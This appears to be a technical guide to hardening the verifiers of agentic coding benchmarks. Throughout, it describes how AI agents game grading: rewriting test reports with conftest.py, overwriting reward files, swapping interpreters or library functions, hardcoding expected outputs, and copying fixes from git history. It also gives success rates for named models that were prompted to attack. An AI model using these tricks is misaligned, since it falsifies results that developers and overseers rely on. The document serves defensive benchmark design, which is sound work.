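| Weak string matching | A loose text comparison accepts wrong answers | WebArena |
| Evaluation logic gaps | Some path through the scoring code skips the real check | MLE-bench |
| Trusting untrusted output | The evaluator accepts results that the agent could have written | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
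| Excessive permissions | The agent has rights that the task does not require | None |

BenchJack reported 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. On the tenth, AgentBench, its attack passed all 300 tasks in one part and failed the other 603. BenchJack found few isolation failures, but each tended to affect every task in its benchmark. It found far more cases of code execution and faulty scoring logic, which an attacker usually has to exploit task by task. BenchJack was prompted to hack the benchmarks and could read their source code.

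SWE-bench Verified is the clearest example of a benchmark that accepts results the agent can alter. It applies the agent's patch (a list of file changes) in a container and runs the project's tests there. It restores the test files that CAISI saw models editing, but it leaves new files in place. When pytest starts, it loads a configuration file called conftest.py from the project's top directory, and code in that file can change how pytest reports results. Wang and colleagues submitted a nine-line conftest.py that changed every reported outcome to a pass, and it worked on all 500 tasks.

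Pytest ran the real tests in that attack. The flaw was that the benchmark read their outcomes from a process that had also loaded the agent's code. A fresh container alone would not have fixed this, because a patch can add a file anywhere in the project.

FrontierSWE has 17 programming tasks that allow up to 20 hours each. The agent and the verifier run one after the other in the same container, as the same user. At the end of grading, a script writes the score to a directory, and the benchmark reads it from there. The agent can also write to that directory, so it can put a top score there before grading begins. If the test script then stops early, perhaps because a file is missing, nothing overwrites the false score. The attack also replaced the Python interpreter so that the scoring script, if it ran, would record the same false score. The attack received full marks on all 17 tasks.

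Several FrontierSWE tasks also skipped some of their checks for cheating if a certain hidden file existed. The file's name suggests it was meant for the reference solution, but any agent could create it. The reference solution should pass the same checks as an agent's solution.

Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair each benchmark once and then ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped nearly all the original attacks, but the new attacks were often just as successful, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. The FrontierSWE repair was a script that deleted any existing reward file, cleared settings that could load the agent's code, and searched for a genuine Python interpreter. The next attack still passed all 17 tasks. On several of them, the test script stopped before it reached the repair, partly because the experiment used stand-in container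 images with missing files. But the repair would also accept a backup copy of the interpreter as genuine, even one supplied by the agent.

The SkillsBench repair deleted fake tools below a certain file size. Larger fakes survived, and the attack passed 79 of 88 tasks, the same number as before the repair. A script that cleans up a shared container has to recognise everything the agent might have changed, while a fresh container starts without those changes. Wang and colleagues conclude that FrontierSWE needs a separate verifier container.

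### Setting up a separate verifier

Harbor is the framework that runs Terminal-Bench tasks, along with those in FrontierSWE and *Multi-step SWE*. According to Harbor's *Overview*, a task is a directory containing an instruction, an environment and a test script, usually with a reference solution. A file called task.toml holds the settings. Harbor distinguishes a shared mode, in which the verifier runs in the agent's container, from a separate mode, in which it runs in a fresh one. The author switches to the separate mode in task.toml. For the process manager in SETA task 1301, which is a single Python file, the entry would be:

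```toml
artifacts = ["/app/procmgr.py"]

[verifier]
environment_mode = "separate"
```

The artifacts line is the output specification, which lists the paths that Harbor copies from the agent's container into the verifier's. It has to come before the `[verifier]` heading, because TOML assigns every setting below a heading to that heading. The tests directory also needs its own Dockerfile, which defines how to build the verifier's container. Zeng and colleagues build it from the task's original image, not from a container in which the reference solution has already run, because otherwise the verifier's container might already hold the finished work. The Terminal-Bench 3 repository has Harbor instructions for converting a task from the shared mode, with a companion report from May 2026 that covers 230 proposed tasks.

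A practical benefit, according to Harbor, is that the author can install everything the verifier needs in advance, so grading does not depend on an unreliable download. Installing in advance also prevents an attack used in BenchJack's audit. Terminal-Bench downloaded its test runner after the agent had finished, so the attack altered the download tool to deliver a fake runner that reported every test as passed.

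A separate verifier receives no running processes from the agent's container, but it can stay connected to sidecars. These are extra containers that run beside the agent's, for example to host a database. Prime Intellect, a company whose software also runs Harbor tasks, says its version collects the outputs from the agent's container, stops that container, and then collects evidence from the sidecars. Authors can also define hooks that run at collection time. A hook that runs in the agent's container uses whatever tools the agent left there, so its output is no more reliable than any other file from that container.

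Prime Intellect limits the collected files to 32 MiB in total by default and advises authors to raise the limit for virtual machine disks. The Windows XP disk image is larger than 1 GB, so an author who forgets to raise the limit could fail agents that installed Windows correctly.

### Choosing which files to copy

A separate container protects the result only if the output specification is narrow. If it includes an interpreter, a shared library or a directory of installed packages, Harbor will copy the agent's version into the verifier's container, and the agent can tamper with the grading as before.

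Zeng and colleagues generate the first version of the list automatically. They run the reference solution in a disposable container and record which files differ from the original image. They then add paths that the tests refer to, and remove temporary files and installed dependencies. The resulting list is deliberately broad and normally includes the whole working directory, /app/. A task author can then narrow it by checking, for each path the tests open, whether the instruction told the agent to produce it. Paths that belong to the verifier, such as its tests and test data, should never be on the list, because the agent's versions would overwrite the originals.

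The list of files copied to the grader can be too narrow. In the task pytorch-model-cli, the agent must write a command-line program that classifies images. One repair cut the list from all of /app/ to the expected outputs, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. A new honest solution then failed because its launcher depended on a second file, cli_tool.py, that was not on the list. The repair model added the file, and both the stored solutions and a new attempt passed. But another agent's solution could still fail if its second file had a different name. The task author could instead ask for all the code in one named directory, copy that directory, and state in the instruction that nothing outside it will reach the grader.

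Zeng and colleagues tested letting the repair model improve the verifier but not the output specification, which determines which of the agent's files reach the verifier. Claude Opus 5, reading the verifier's source, succeeded in 86.6% of its attacks, compared with 63.1% when the repair model could change both. A good part of the benefit therefore came from changing which files the verifier received.

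For some tasks, the output is an entire codebase. *Multi-step SWE* copies the agent's whole workspace into the verifier's container, though some of its tasks leave build outputs out of the copy. If the agent only had to add a feature to an existing application, Bercovich advises testing the feature with a copy of the original code, so that unrelated changes cannot make the tests pass. The verifier can put the agent's new files into a clean copy of the application and ignore the agent's other edits. The task instructions then need to say which files the agent may change, because otherwise a correct solution that changes another file will fail.

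### Running the agent's code without trusting it

The verifier can read a report or a table as data, without running any of the agent's code. If the agent submits a program, however, the verifier has to run it, and the program might attack the verifier from inside the new container. Zeng, Liu and Lin therefore treat every submission as potentially hostile. Their protections follow the order of the grading steps.

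The verifier first rebuilds the program from source and ignores any compiled version in the workspace, which might not match the source. Rebuilding also means that any rules about the source, such as a required programming language, apply to the program being tested. Build scripts can run arbitrary commands, so the verifier runs the build from an account without administrator rights.

It also runs the program under that account. Zeng and colleagues inspected 11 SETA runs. In one, the submission replaced the verifier's interpreter, and in another, the submission took over a command used for cleanup. The repairs limited what the submitted code could do and protected the verifier's tools.

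The account that runs the submission must not be able to read the expected outputs. One *Multi-step SWE* task is to write a toolchain for the Go programming language in C. A C program that just opened the expected-output files passed 62 of 133 cases against an early verifier. Zeng, Liu and Lin fixed this by making the files readable only by root and running the submission without root privileges. It is safer still to keep the expected outputs out of the container until the submitted program has stopped.

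Read access was one of several problems in a KernelBench task that asks for a fast program to compute averages on a graphics processor. One submission overwrote the saved reference results with zeros and then returned zeros itself, so the two matched. After a repair narrowed the output specification, the next submission read the saved results and returned them as its own. The verifier was then changed to run the submission before creating the reference results, and the next attack changed the reference program instead. The final repair ran the submission as an unprivileged user in its own directory and kept the reference program in a protected location. The author of a test like this has to protect the reference program as well as its results.

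Finally, the submission must not be able to set the score. In the SMB server task, the agent writes a file-sharing server, and an early verifier passed a submission whose background process rewrote the reward file. Testing in a fresh container does not prevent this by itself, because the verifier has to start the submitted server, and that server can start other processes. The verifiers now send the score through a channel that the agent's code cannot write to. They also stop all the agent's processes before computing the reward, because stopping only the main program would leave the background process running.

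File permissions do not stop every attack. In the Arquillian task, the agent has to move a Java testing project from Java 6 to Java 25, and the verifier runs the project's tests with JUnit, a standard test runner. Java looks for code in an ordered list of places called the classpath and uses the first match. The attack included a class with the same name as one in JUnit, and this fake class reported that every test had passed. Java found the fake class before the real one, so the attack did not have to change any protected file. The fix was to put the verifier's own copy of JUnit first on the classpath.

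### When tests and submitted code share a process

Many test suites import the submitted code and call its functions. The tests and the submission then share a process and its memory, so file permissions no longer separate them. The submitted code can change a library function that the tests use later, and it can end the process before the tests finish.

Zeng and colleagues describe a series of attacks on one such task, swe-bench-astropy-1. Astropy is a Python library for astronomy that lets users combine simple mathematical models into compound ones. The agent has to fix a function that returns a matrix showing which outputs of a compound model depend on which inputs. The function gives wrong answers when one compound model contains another.

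Moving the grading to a fresh container did not protect this task at first. The output specification covered all of /app/, so the agent's versions of the tests were copied into the new container and replaced the real ones. The first repair copied only the file that contained the function and added the verifier's own tests.

The tests compared matrices using a helper function from NumPy, a numerical library. The attacker next replaced this function with one that did nothing, so every comparison passed. The repair model wrote a new comparison function that did not use NumPy's. The submitted code then looked up which test was calling it and overwrote the new function too. So the repair model put the comparisons directly into the tests, leaving no separate function to replace.

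Later submissions returned made-up answers for the specific test cases, skipped tests, or ended the process early. The final repairs checked correctness independently and required every test to run to completion. Claude Opus 5 failed to beat the final verifier in three attempts, even though it could read the verifier. It beat another version in all three attempts. The repair model had fixed that version only once, and it still used NumPy's replaceable helpers.

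NetArena, a benchmark on managing computer networks, had the same problem after its repair. It runs the agent's Python function in the same process as the evaluator and then compares two graphs. The repair restored the evaluator's own functions if a submission had changed them. The next attack changed the graph library's comparison function, which the repair did not check, and 3,487 of 5,030 queries passed. An author who repairs such functions one at a time will eventually miss one. Three rules deal with the problem more generally.

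**Count the tests that ran.** Let *D* be the set of tests that the verifier is supposed to run, *P* the set reported as passed, and *F* the set reported as failed or stopped by an error. A run should pass only if

*D* ≠ ∅, *D* ⊆ *P* and *F* = ∅.

Terminal-Bench's scoring code checked only that every reported result was a pass, so an empty report met the condition because it contained no failures. SWE-bench Pro originally checked only that *D* ⊆ *P*, meaning that every required test was reported as passed, so an attack could make up a long list of passed tests that happened to include the required ones. Requiring *F* = ∅, meaning that no test was reported as failed, catches a fake pass printed after a real failure, but not a report that is entirely fake.

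**A missing result should count as a failure.** A process that ends early can still return the exit code for success, and pytest does not count a skipped test as a failure. In about 13 SkillsBench tasks, the tests skipped themselves if the agent's output was missing; the repaired tests fail instead. In MLE-bench, an error during scoring produced no score, and later code did not treat the missing score as a failure. In *Multi-step SWE*, a step scores zero if the build fails, if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should, or if grading exceeds its time limit.

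**The verifier should compare outputs outside the submitted process.** The first two rules work only if the submission cannot write the report. For the Astropy task, the verifier could run the submitted code in a separate process under an unprivileged account and send it a description of one nested model. The submission would return a matrix as plain text, and the verifier would compare it with the correct one in its own process, where the submission's changes to NumPy have no effect. If the submission exits early, the verifier receives no matrix and records a failure.

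The verifier must treat what it receives as data. AgentBench's evaluator ran in a separate process, but it passed the agent's answer to a Python function that executes text as code. A single answer could change the evaluator's comparison function for every later task. The verifier can avoid this by using a parser that accepts only numbers, strings and lists, or by checking that the answer matches a fixed format before using it. The verifier should also limit the size of the reply and the time it waits for one.

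Running the code separately takes longer. It is easy when a function takes a model and returns a matrix, but harder when tests need to inspect complicated objects in memory. In that case, the test author can write a small program that runs beside the submission and converts the objects to text. The submission can interfere with that program, but it can only change the answer it sends, which the verifier still checks. A submission can still pass by recognising a test case and returning a stored correct answer.

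### What separation achieved on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks

Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of moving verifiers to a fresh container before making any other repair. Three models attacked 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts per task, under three conditions: with descriptions of eight publicly known exploits, with no help, and with read access to the verifier's source and the output specification. An attack counted as successful only if it earned the full reward and a model judge confirmed that it was a hack.

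| Attacker | Verifier | Given known exploits | No help | Given the verifier's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Shared | 95.4% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Separate | 18.3% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Shared | 88.2% | 43.5% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Separate | 3.9% | 19.9% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Shared | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Separate | 3.3% | 19.9% | 78.4% |

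When Claude Opus 5 had known exploits to guide it, it went from succeeding in almost every attempt to fewer than one in five once the verifier was separate. When it had the verifier's source, its success rate hardly fell. GPT-5.6 Sol even did better against the separate verifier when it could read the source, and Zeng and colleagues do not explain why.

The eight exploits account for most of this gap because they all attack the environment the tests run in. Four replace tools that download or start the test runner. Two replace the shell or the Python interpreter, one uses a background process to swap the test script, and one loads the agent's code into the verifier's programs. All eight work only if the verifier runs in a container that the agent has altered. In a fresh container, the replaced tools are absent and the background process is not running.

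An agent that reads the verifier's source can learn which assertions its output has to satisfy, and so what a fake needs to contain. Separation doesn't stop that fake from reaching the verifier, because the agent can put it in a file that the benchmark is supposed to copy. Submitted code can also attack the tests while they run, as in the Astropy task.

The 18.3% figure understates how much an attacker without the source could still exploit. The 30.1% that Opus 5 achieved without help is more useful, because after separation all three models did worse with the known exploits than with no help. Zeng and colleagues suggest that fixed advice becomes less relevant once the environment changes, and that an attacker may waste attempts on methods that no longer work.

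Separation did not seem to hurt honest work. When asked to solve the tasks properly, Opus 5 succeeded in 93.1% of attempts before separation and 94.4% after, and the other two models' success rates changed by less than one percentage point. But Zeng and colleagues kept only tasks that a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, could still solve after the conversion. That excludes tasks that the conversion broke, so these figures are weak evidence of how often conversion goes wrong. All 102 remaining tasks were also ones that Luna could hack, so the attack rates do not apply to Terminal-Bench as a whole.

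On 155 SETA tasks, separation helped less. Opus 5's success rate fell from 98.7% to 39.1% with known exploits, from 90.1% to 62.8% without help, and only from 98.9% to 95.1% with the source.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether better checks could make up for a shared container. They ran their full procedure, which repeatedly attacks and repairs a verifier, on the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with and without separation. In shared containers, up to 15 rounds of repair lowered Opus 5's success rate with known exploits from 95.4% to 82.0%. Separation alone lowered it to 18.3%, and separation and repair together lowered it to 5.2%. An author who has time for only one of these changes would do better to separate the verifier.

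### Restricting the agent's permissions instead

An author could keep the shared container and take away the agent's root access. Root would own the verifier's tools, tests and reward file, and the agent would work from an ordinary account. The verifier could then still inspect running processes, which a separate verifier cannot do. Wang and colleagues include this approach in their checklist for benchmark authors, for cases where the agent and the evaluator must share an environment. They also recommend that agents not run as root by default.

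Bercovich argues against restricting agents in this way and prefers to give them unrestricted access. Terminal-Bench supports both root and ordinary accounts, but he finds that limiting permissions makes tasks harder in an uninteresting way, because agents spend time getting around the restrictions. Many system administration tasks also require root access, since an agent cannot install a display driver or change what starts at boot from an ordinary account.

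Restrictions also leave gaps. The SWE-bench attack needed only the ability to add a file to the project, which every honest agent needs. On MLE-bench, file permissions protected the private answers, but the benchmark had split public data into training and test sets with a fixed random seed. The attack recovered the answers by repeating the split, without opening the protected files, and succeeded on 74 of 75 competitions.

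On the evidence from Terminal-Bench and FrontierSWE, separation is the better default. Bercovich's objection does not apply because the agent is unrestricted while it works. Restricting the submitted code during grading doesn't hinder the agent, as long as the instruction says which account the program will run under. Restricting the agent itself makes sense when the verifier has to examine a live system it cannot restart and the task can be done without root.

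Some permissions should not be granted in either arrangement. AgentBench gave one of its containers access to the socket that controls Docker, although the task only involved answering questions about a database. Code that gained control of that container could have taken over the host machine and every other container on it, including one running a separate verifier.

Some submissions, such as a script that configures a display driver, have to run as root even during grading. File permissions inside the verifier's container cannot stop such a program from reading the answers or changing the score, so the author has to keep the answers and the score somewhere else, for example in a third container that sends test inputs to the submission and receives only its replies.

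## Making stored, copied and guessed answers fail

A verifier that runs in a clean container can still pass a submission that returns correct answers without computing them. The agent may have stored the expected outputs in its program, copied a finished solution, or guessed. To fail such a submission, the verifier's author has to use test inputs whose answers the agent could not have known and keep finished solutions out of reach while the agent works.

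### Asking for a program instead of an answer

Bercovich found that tasks that ask for software are usually easier to check than tasks that ask for an answer. The verifier can run a program on thousands of inputs generated after the agent has finished, whereas it can compare an answer only once.

Some tasks produce only an answer to check. If an agent has to find out which of eight disks brought down a server, a guess is right one time in eight. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends making the answer complex enough to rule out guessing, and preventing an agent from passing by listing every possible answer. For the disk task, the task writer could ask for the disk's serial number, the time of the first error and the damaged files, and reject any reply that contains more than that.

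Zhu and colleagues found both weaknesses in τ-bench, where agents handle requests from customers of an airline and a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed all of these tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. In a few other tasks, the verifier only searched the reply for certain text, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database. Requiring a refusal with a reason in a fixed format could fix the impossible tasks, and comparing the entire reply with the expected answer could fix the text search.

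### Three versions of a log check

Suppose a task gives the agent a web server log at /app/access.log. Each line records one request:

```text
192.0.2.1 - - [07/Oct/2026:10:00:00 +0000] "GET /login HTTP/1.1" 200 512
```

Here /login is the requested path and 200 is the status code. Codes of 500 and above mean that the server failed. The task is to write a script, /app/summarise.py, that reads a log from standard input and prints a JSON object (a common text format for structured data). The object must contain the number of requests, the number of server errors and the most requested path. If paths tie, the script must report the first in alphabetical order. The agent must also run the script on the supplied log and save the result as /app/summary.json.

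Version 1 of the verifier checks that the file exists:

```python
def test_summary():
    assert Path("/app/summary.json").exists()
```

An empty file passes. Version 2 compares the contents with values that the author worked out in advance:

```python
def test_summary():
    summary = json.loads(Path("/app/summary.json").read_text())
    assert summary == {"requests": 5000, "errors": 37, "top_path": "/login"}
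```

This check accepts any file with the right three values, even if the script is missing. The agent might have found the values with a few shell commands, or in an answer file that the author forgot to delete. Running the script on the supplied log would not help much, because a script that always prints these three values would pass too.

Version 3 runs the script on 300 logs that the verifier creates during grading:

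```python
import json, random, secrets
from collections import Counter

LINE = '192.0.2.1 - - [07/Oct/2026:10:00:00 +0000] "GET {} HTTP/1.1" {} 512\n'

def make_case(rng):
    paths = ["/" + "".join(rng.choices("abcdefgh", k=6)) for _ in range(20)]
    rows = [(rng.choice(paths), rng.choice([200, 301, 404, 500, 503]))
            for _ in range(rng.randint(1, 400))]
    counts = Counter(path for path, status in rows)
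    expected = {"requests": len(rows),
                "errors": sum(status >= 500 for path, status in rows),
                "top_path": min(counts, key=lambda p: (-counts[p], p))}
    return "".join(LINE.format(*row) for row in rows), expected

def test_generated_logs():
    seed = secrets.randbits(64)
    print("seed:", seed)
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    for _ in range(300):
        log, expected = make_case(rng)
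        assert json.loads(run_submission(log)) == expected
```

The example leaves out the helper run_submission, which starts the agent's script in a separate process under an unprivileged account, sends it the log, and returns what the script prints. The expected answer exists only in the verifier's memory, so the script can't read it from a file.

The function make_case chooses the requests, computes the answer from them, and then writes the log text. The verifier therefore never has to read a log, so it can't make the same parsing mistake as the agent's script. The author should still keep version 2's assertion, because the instruction also requires the saved file.

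Version 3 rejects a script with stored answers, but it still accepts some bad ones. A script that counts only codes 500 and 503 as errors passes, because the generator produces no other server errors. So does a script that crashes on an empty log, since every generated log has at least one line. A script that finds the path by counting spaces also passes, although it would misread a line with a dash in place of the request, which some servers write when a client connects and sends nothing. More random logs from the same generator would not expose these faults.

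### How many random cases are enough

Let *f* be the share of the generator's inputs on which a program gives a wrong answer. If the verifier draws *n* inputs independently and requires every answer to be right, the program passes with probability

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Wrong on | 10 cases | 100 cases | 299 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of inputs | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
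| 1% of inputs | 90% | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% of inputs | 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

If a fault affects a fraction *f* of inputs, the verifier needs about 3/*f* cases to cut the faulty script's chance of passing to 5%. For the log script, 300 cases are quick to run. If each case takes a minute, the author has to decide how rare a fault the verifier needs to catch.

The same formula applies to guesses. Suppose a program must say whether a file contains malware, and 90% of the test files are clean. A program that always answers "clean" passes ten independent cases with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If each file is equally likely to be clean or infected, the probability falls to 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. If the verifier instead uses exactly five files of each kind, a constant answer always fails. A program that guesses at random would still pass about once in a thousand attempts.

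A random guess that passes once in a thousand attempts may pass too often for reinforcement learning. If a guess passes with probability *p*, at least one of *k* independent attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For the ten balanced cases and a thousand attempts, that is 62%. Twenty balanced cases reduce it to about 0.1%. It also helps to make the program report more than a yes or no, such as where in the file the malware begins.

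### Adding the rare cases by hand

*f* depends on the generator as well as on the program. If the log generator allowed lengths from 0 to 400 lines, an empty log would appear in one of every 401 cases on average, and a run of 300 cases would have a 47% chance of not including one. The generator as written never produces an empty log. The author can add one as a fixed case so that every run includes it.

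To find such cases, the author can look through the instruction for places where the correct behaviour changes. For the log script, the cases would include an empty log, a single line, a tie between paths, codes 499, 500 and 599, and a final line without a newline. The instruction has to specify what the script should do in each case. It doesn't yet define the most requested path for an empty log, so the author has to add a rule, such as printing null, before testing that case.

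Random inputs can also leave something important fixed. KernelBench tests code for graphics processors on arrays of random numbers. Zhu and colleagues found that it varied the numbers but not the arrays' shape or layout in memory. They found that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

The correct output must also vary across the test inputs. ReLU, a function common in neural networks, returns positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Zhu and colleagues note that random negative inputs can't distinguish a real implementation from a program that always returns zero, because both get every answer right. Grading a few programs that always return the same value will expose such inputs.

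### Four ways to produce unseen cases

**Secret random seeds.** A random generator computes its whole sequence from one number, the seed, so anyone with the seed and the generator can reproduce every test case. A fixed seed exposed MLE-bench's private answers. Version 3 of the log check picks its seed during grading, after the agent has finished, and prints it so the author can repeat a failed run.

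Fresh seeds make a program's score depend partly on luck. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 100 random cases in 37% of gradings. To compare several models, the author can use one secret seed for all of them and replace it before the next comparison. This tests every model on the same cases, although luck still affects the scores.

**Altered public tests.** Many standards come with official tests, which are usually thorough but public, so an agent may remember their expected outputs from training or find them online. One *Multi-step SWE* task asks for a program that executes transactions for Ethereum, a blockchain whose participants must all compute identical results. Zeng, Liu and Lin grade the program with both the public tests and copies in which they changed account balances and gas limits. A gas limit caps the computation a transaction may use, so lowering it can make a successful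 transaction fail. A program that looks up the published result will then be wrong.

A change to a test input must also change the expected output, or a stored answer will still pass. The published answer then no longer applies, so the check's author needs a trusted implementation to compute the new one. Small changes to official tests keep much of their coverage, including boundary cases that a random generator would rarely produce.

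**Some properties hold for any input.** Someone writing a check may not know the correct output but still know how outputs must relate to each other. Reversing the lines of a log should not change its summary. Joining a log to a copy of itself should double both counts and leave the top path unchanged. The verifier can check these relations on any log, including a real one that nobody has summarised.

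A property check alone is easy to pass. A script that always prints zero requests, zero errors and the same path satisfies both relations, since twice zero is zero. Similarly, a program that copies a file unchanged passes a check that compressing and then decompressing the file returns the original. The check's author can add a few cases with known answers, or a second requirement that conflicts with the shortcut, such as a maximum size for the compressed file.

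**Rewritten but equivalent problems.** The verifier can also change the names in a problem while keeping its structure. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tests this on logic puzzles about trains. A model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must find a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The original verifier checks whether the rule gives the right direction for each of these trains, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

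Helff and colleagues gave every train and car a new name, kept the colours and other attributes the same, and tested the model's answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails because those names no longer occur. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original puzzle and failed the renamed one.

Together, the models took 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers looked like rules but contained a long list of particular cars, which a human reviewer might have overlooked. Only models trained by reinforcement learning with an automatic verifier took these shortcuts, but those models differ from the others in many other ways.

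Helff and colleagues provide better evidence that the verifier matters, because they trained two copies of the same model and varied only the verifier. Scores on original and renamed puzzles diverged during training with the original verifier but stayed together with the renaming verifier. The study covers only one kind of puzzle, but renaming is easy to apply elsewhere. For example, giving files neutral names exposes a disk health script that takes its answers from names such as healthy_ssd.

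The author has to check that the new problem is equivalent to the original. If the verifier renames the paths in a log, the counts should stay the same and the top path should change to its new name. But ties go to the first path in alphabetical order, so a renaming that changes this order can change which path wins. The verifier has to either preserve the order or avoid ties.

### Finding a trustworthy expected value

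Generated cases need correct answers, and often no second program exists to supply them. In the log example, the author avoids this problem by choosing the data first and writing the input afterwards. This works whenever constructing a problem from its solution is easier than solving it. An author can multiply two primes and ask for the factors, or damage a known file and ask the agent's program to restore it. The damage should resemble real damage, or the program could succeed by undoing the author's particular method.

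A verifier can check some answers without having the correct ones in advance. If a program has to produce a timetable, the verifier can confirm that every class appears once and that no teacher is in two rooms at the same time. A task that asks for the best timetable is harder to check, because the verifier also needs the best possible score. For small inputs, a slow program that tries every possibility can find that score. It may take only a few lines, and its simplicity makes mistakes less likely. The verifier can then compare results with the exact best score on small inputs and check the constraints on large ones.

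Another source is material that existed before the task. Zeng, Liu and Lin use official test suites for languages and protocols, and compare an agent's database engine with the standard version of SQLite. For migrations, they record the original application's behaviour and change the recording only where the instruction documents a change. A recording includes the original's bugs, so the instruction must state clearly that the agent should preserve existing behaviour.

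The reference solution is convenient but less reliable as a source. If the instruction leaves a detail open, the reference solution's output records the author's choice as the only right answer. A second person can write a solution from the instruction alone, and the author can then run both solutions on generated inputs and investigate every disagreement. Agreement is good evidence but not proof, because both people may have misread the same sentence. A few cases worked out by hand provide a further check.

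### What visible tests miss: SpecBench

Developers often give an agent tests so that it can check its progress. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far success on such tests overstates the quality of the work. In its 30 tasks, the agent builds system software, from a JSON parser with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel with one of 110,000. The agent receives a specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering one feature. The verifier later runs an average of 93 hidden tests that combine those features in ways the specification already requires.

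For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately. A held-out test may do all three in one query. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

Δ = *s*(visible) − *s*(held-out),

where *s* is the share of tests passed. Nearly all the agents' visible scores were close to the maximum, but their held-out scores varied widely.

The most extreme result came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a task to write a C compiler. It compiled the visible test programs with a compiler already on the system, saved their outputs, and wrote a 2,900-line program that recognised each test and printed the stored result. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A search program selected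 the fake compiler over the real one because it chose among the agent's versions by visible score.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked alone but failed in combination. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code could not use columns from joined tables. The *SpecBench* abstract says the gap between visible and held-out pass rates grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body gives 27 points and applies that figure to the 90th percentile of runs, so it describes the worst results, not typical ones. Code size explains only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21).

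Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. Suppose each feature of an honestly written program works 95% of the time, independently of the others. Tests of single features then pass 95% of the time, but tests that combine four features pass only 81% of the time, a gap of nearly 14 points with no cheating. The gap is still useful to the author of a verifier because it measures how much the visible tests overstate the work. It is less useful for detecting dishonesty, and Zhao and colleagues report that the earlier EvilGenie study found model judges better at that than held-out tests.

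When the agent could see more tests, including ones that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler rose by 25 points. Visible tests can guide an agent, but the verifier still needs hidden ones. *Multi-step SWE* uses both. On the CSS layout task, one agent's engine passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. The public tests included two layouts with floating elements, while the hidden tests included 22.

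Hidden cases have to cover different kinds of use. More single-feature queries would not have exposed the faulty database. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a well-known suite of more than 900 programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The suite did not include programs of this kind.

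### Answers left in the image and in git history

Hidden test cases do little to catch an agent that copies a complete, correct solution, because the copied program gives the right output for every input. The author therefore has to keep finished solutions out of the image, and put the tests, expected outputs and reference solution in directories that the benchmark adds only for grading.

Tasks based on real software bugs can leak the answer in a less obvious way, through git, which stores a project's history as a series of commits. The task author usually downloads the project and returns its files to the commit just before the fix. But the download may still contain later commits, including the fix itself, and the agent can read them with ordinary git commands.

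Poolside, a company that trains coding models, discovered this leak in May 2026 after a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the public leaderboard. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) explains that the model had searched the whole history for keywords from the task and read the fix. Other models do this too. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the fix for a bug in Django, a web framework, and reproduced it along with its comments.

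*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured scores on SWE-Bench Pro before and after removing the later commits. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) did the same on SWE-bench Multilingual, where none of eight models scored higher after the removal.

| Benchmark | Model | Fall in score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 |
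| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Kimi 2.6 | 5.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Qwen 3.6-flash | 2.0 |

These drops in score depend on how often a model happens to look at the history. When a smaller model, Qwen3.6 27B, was instructed to inspect it, the leak raised its score by 17 points. GPT-5.4 displayed the fix in 5.3% of tasks but lost only 3.3 points without it, perhaps because it could solve some of those tasks anyway.

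Partial clean-ups can leave the fix in a project's history. The Multilingual benchmark's build code removed the link to each project's online copy, but for languages other than Python it left the later commits on disk. Adams and colleagues found that labels called tags could also lead to the fix after the other branches were gone. The surest repair is to delete the history and start a new one with a single commit containing the faulty code, as in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026).

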